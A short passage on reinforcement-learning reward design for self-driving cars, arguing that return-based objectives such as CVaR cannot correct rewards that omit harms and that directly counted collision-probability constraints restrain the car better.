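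A team may find it easier to agree on a limit of one wreck per hundred deliveries than on the penalty for a wreck. But an objective based on return can't correct a return that leaves out the harm. CVaR would not account for the broken gas pipe if the episode ended at the slip. If a driving reward ranks a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked, as most in the audit did, even a car that planned only for that worst case would choose to drive. A limit on the probability of a collision would still restrain the car, as long as the designer counts collisions directly instead of inferring them from the return.
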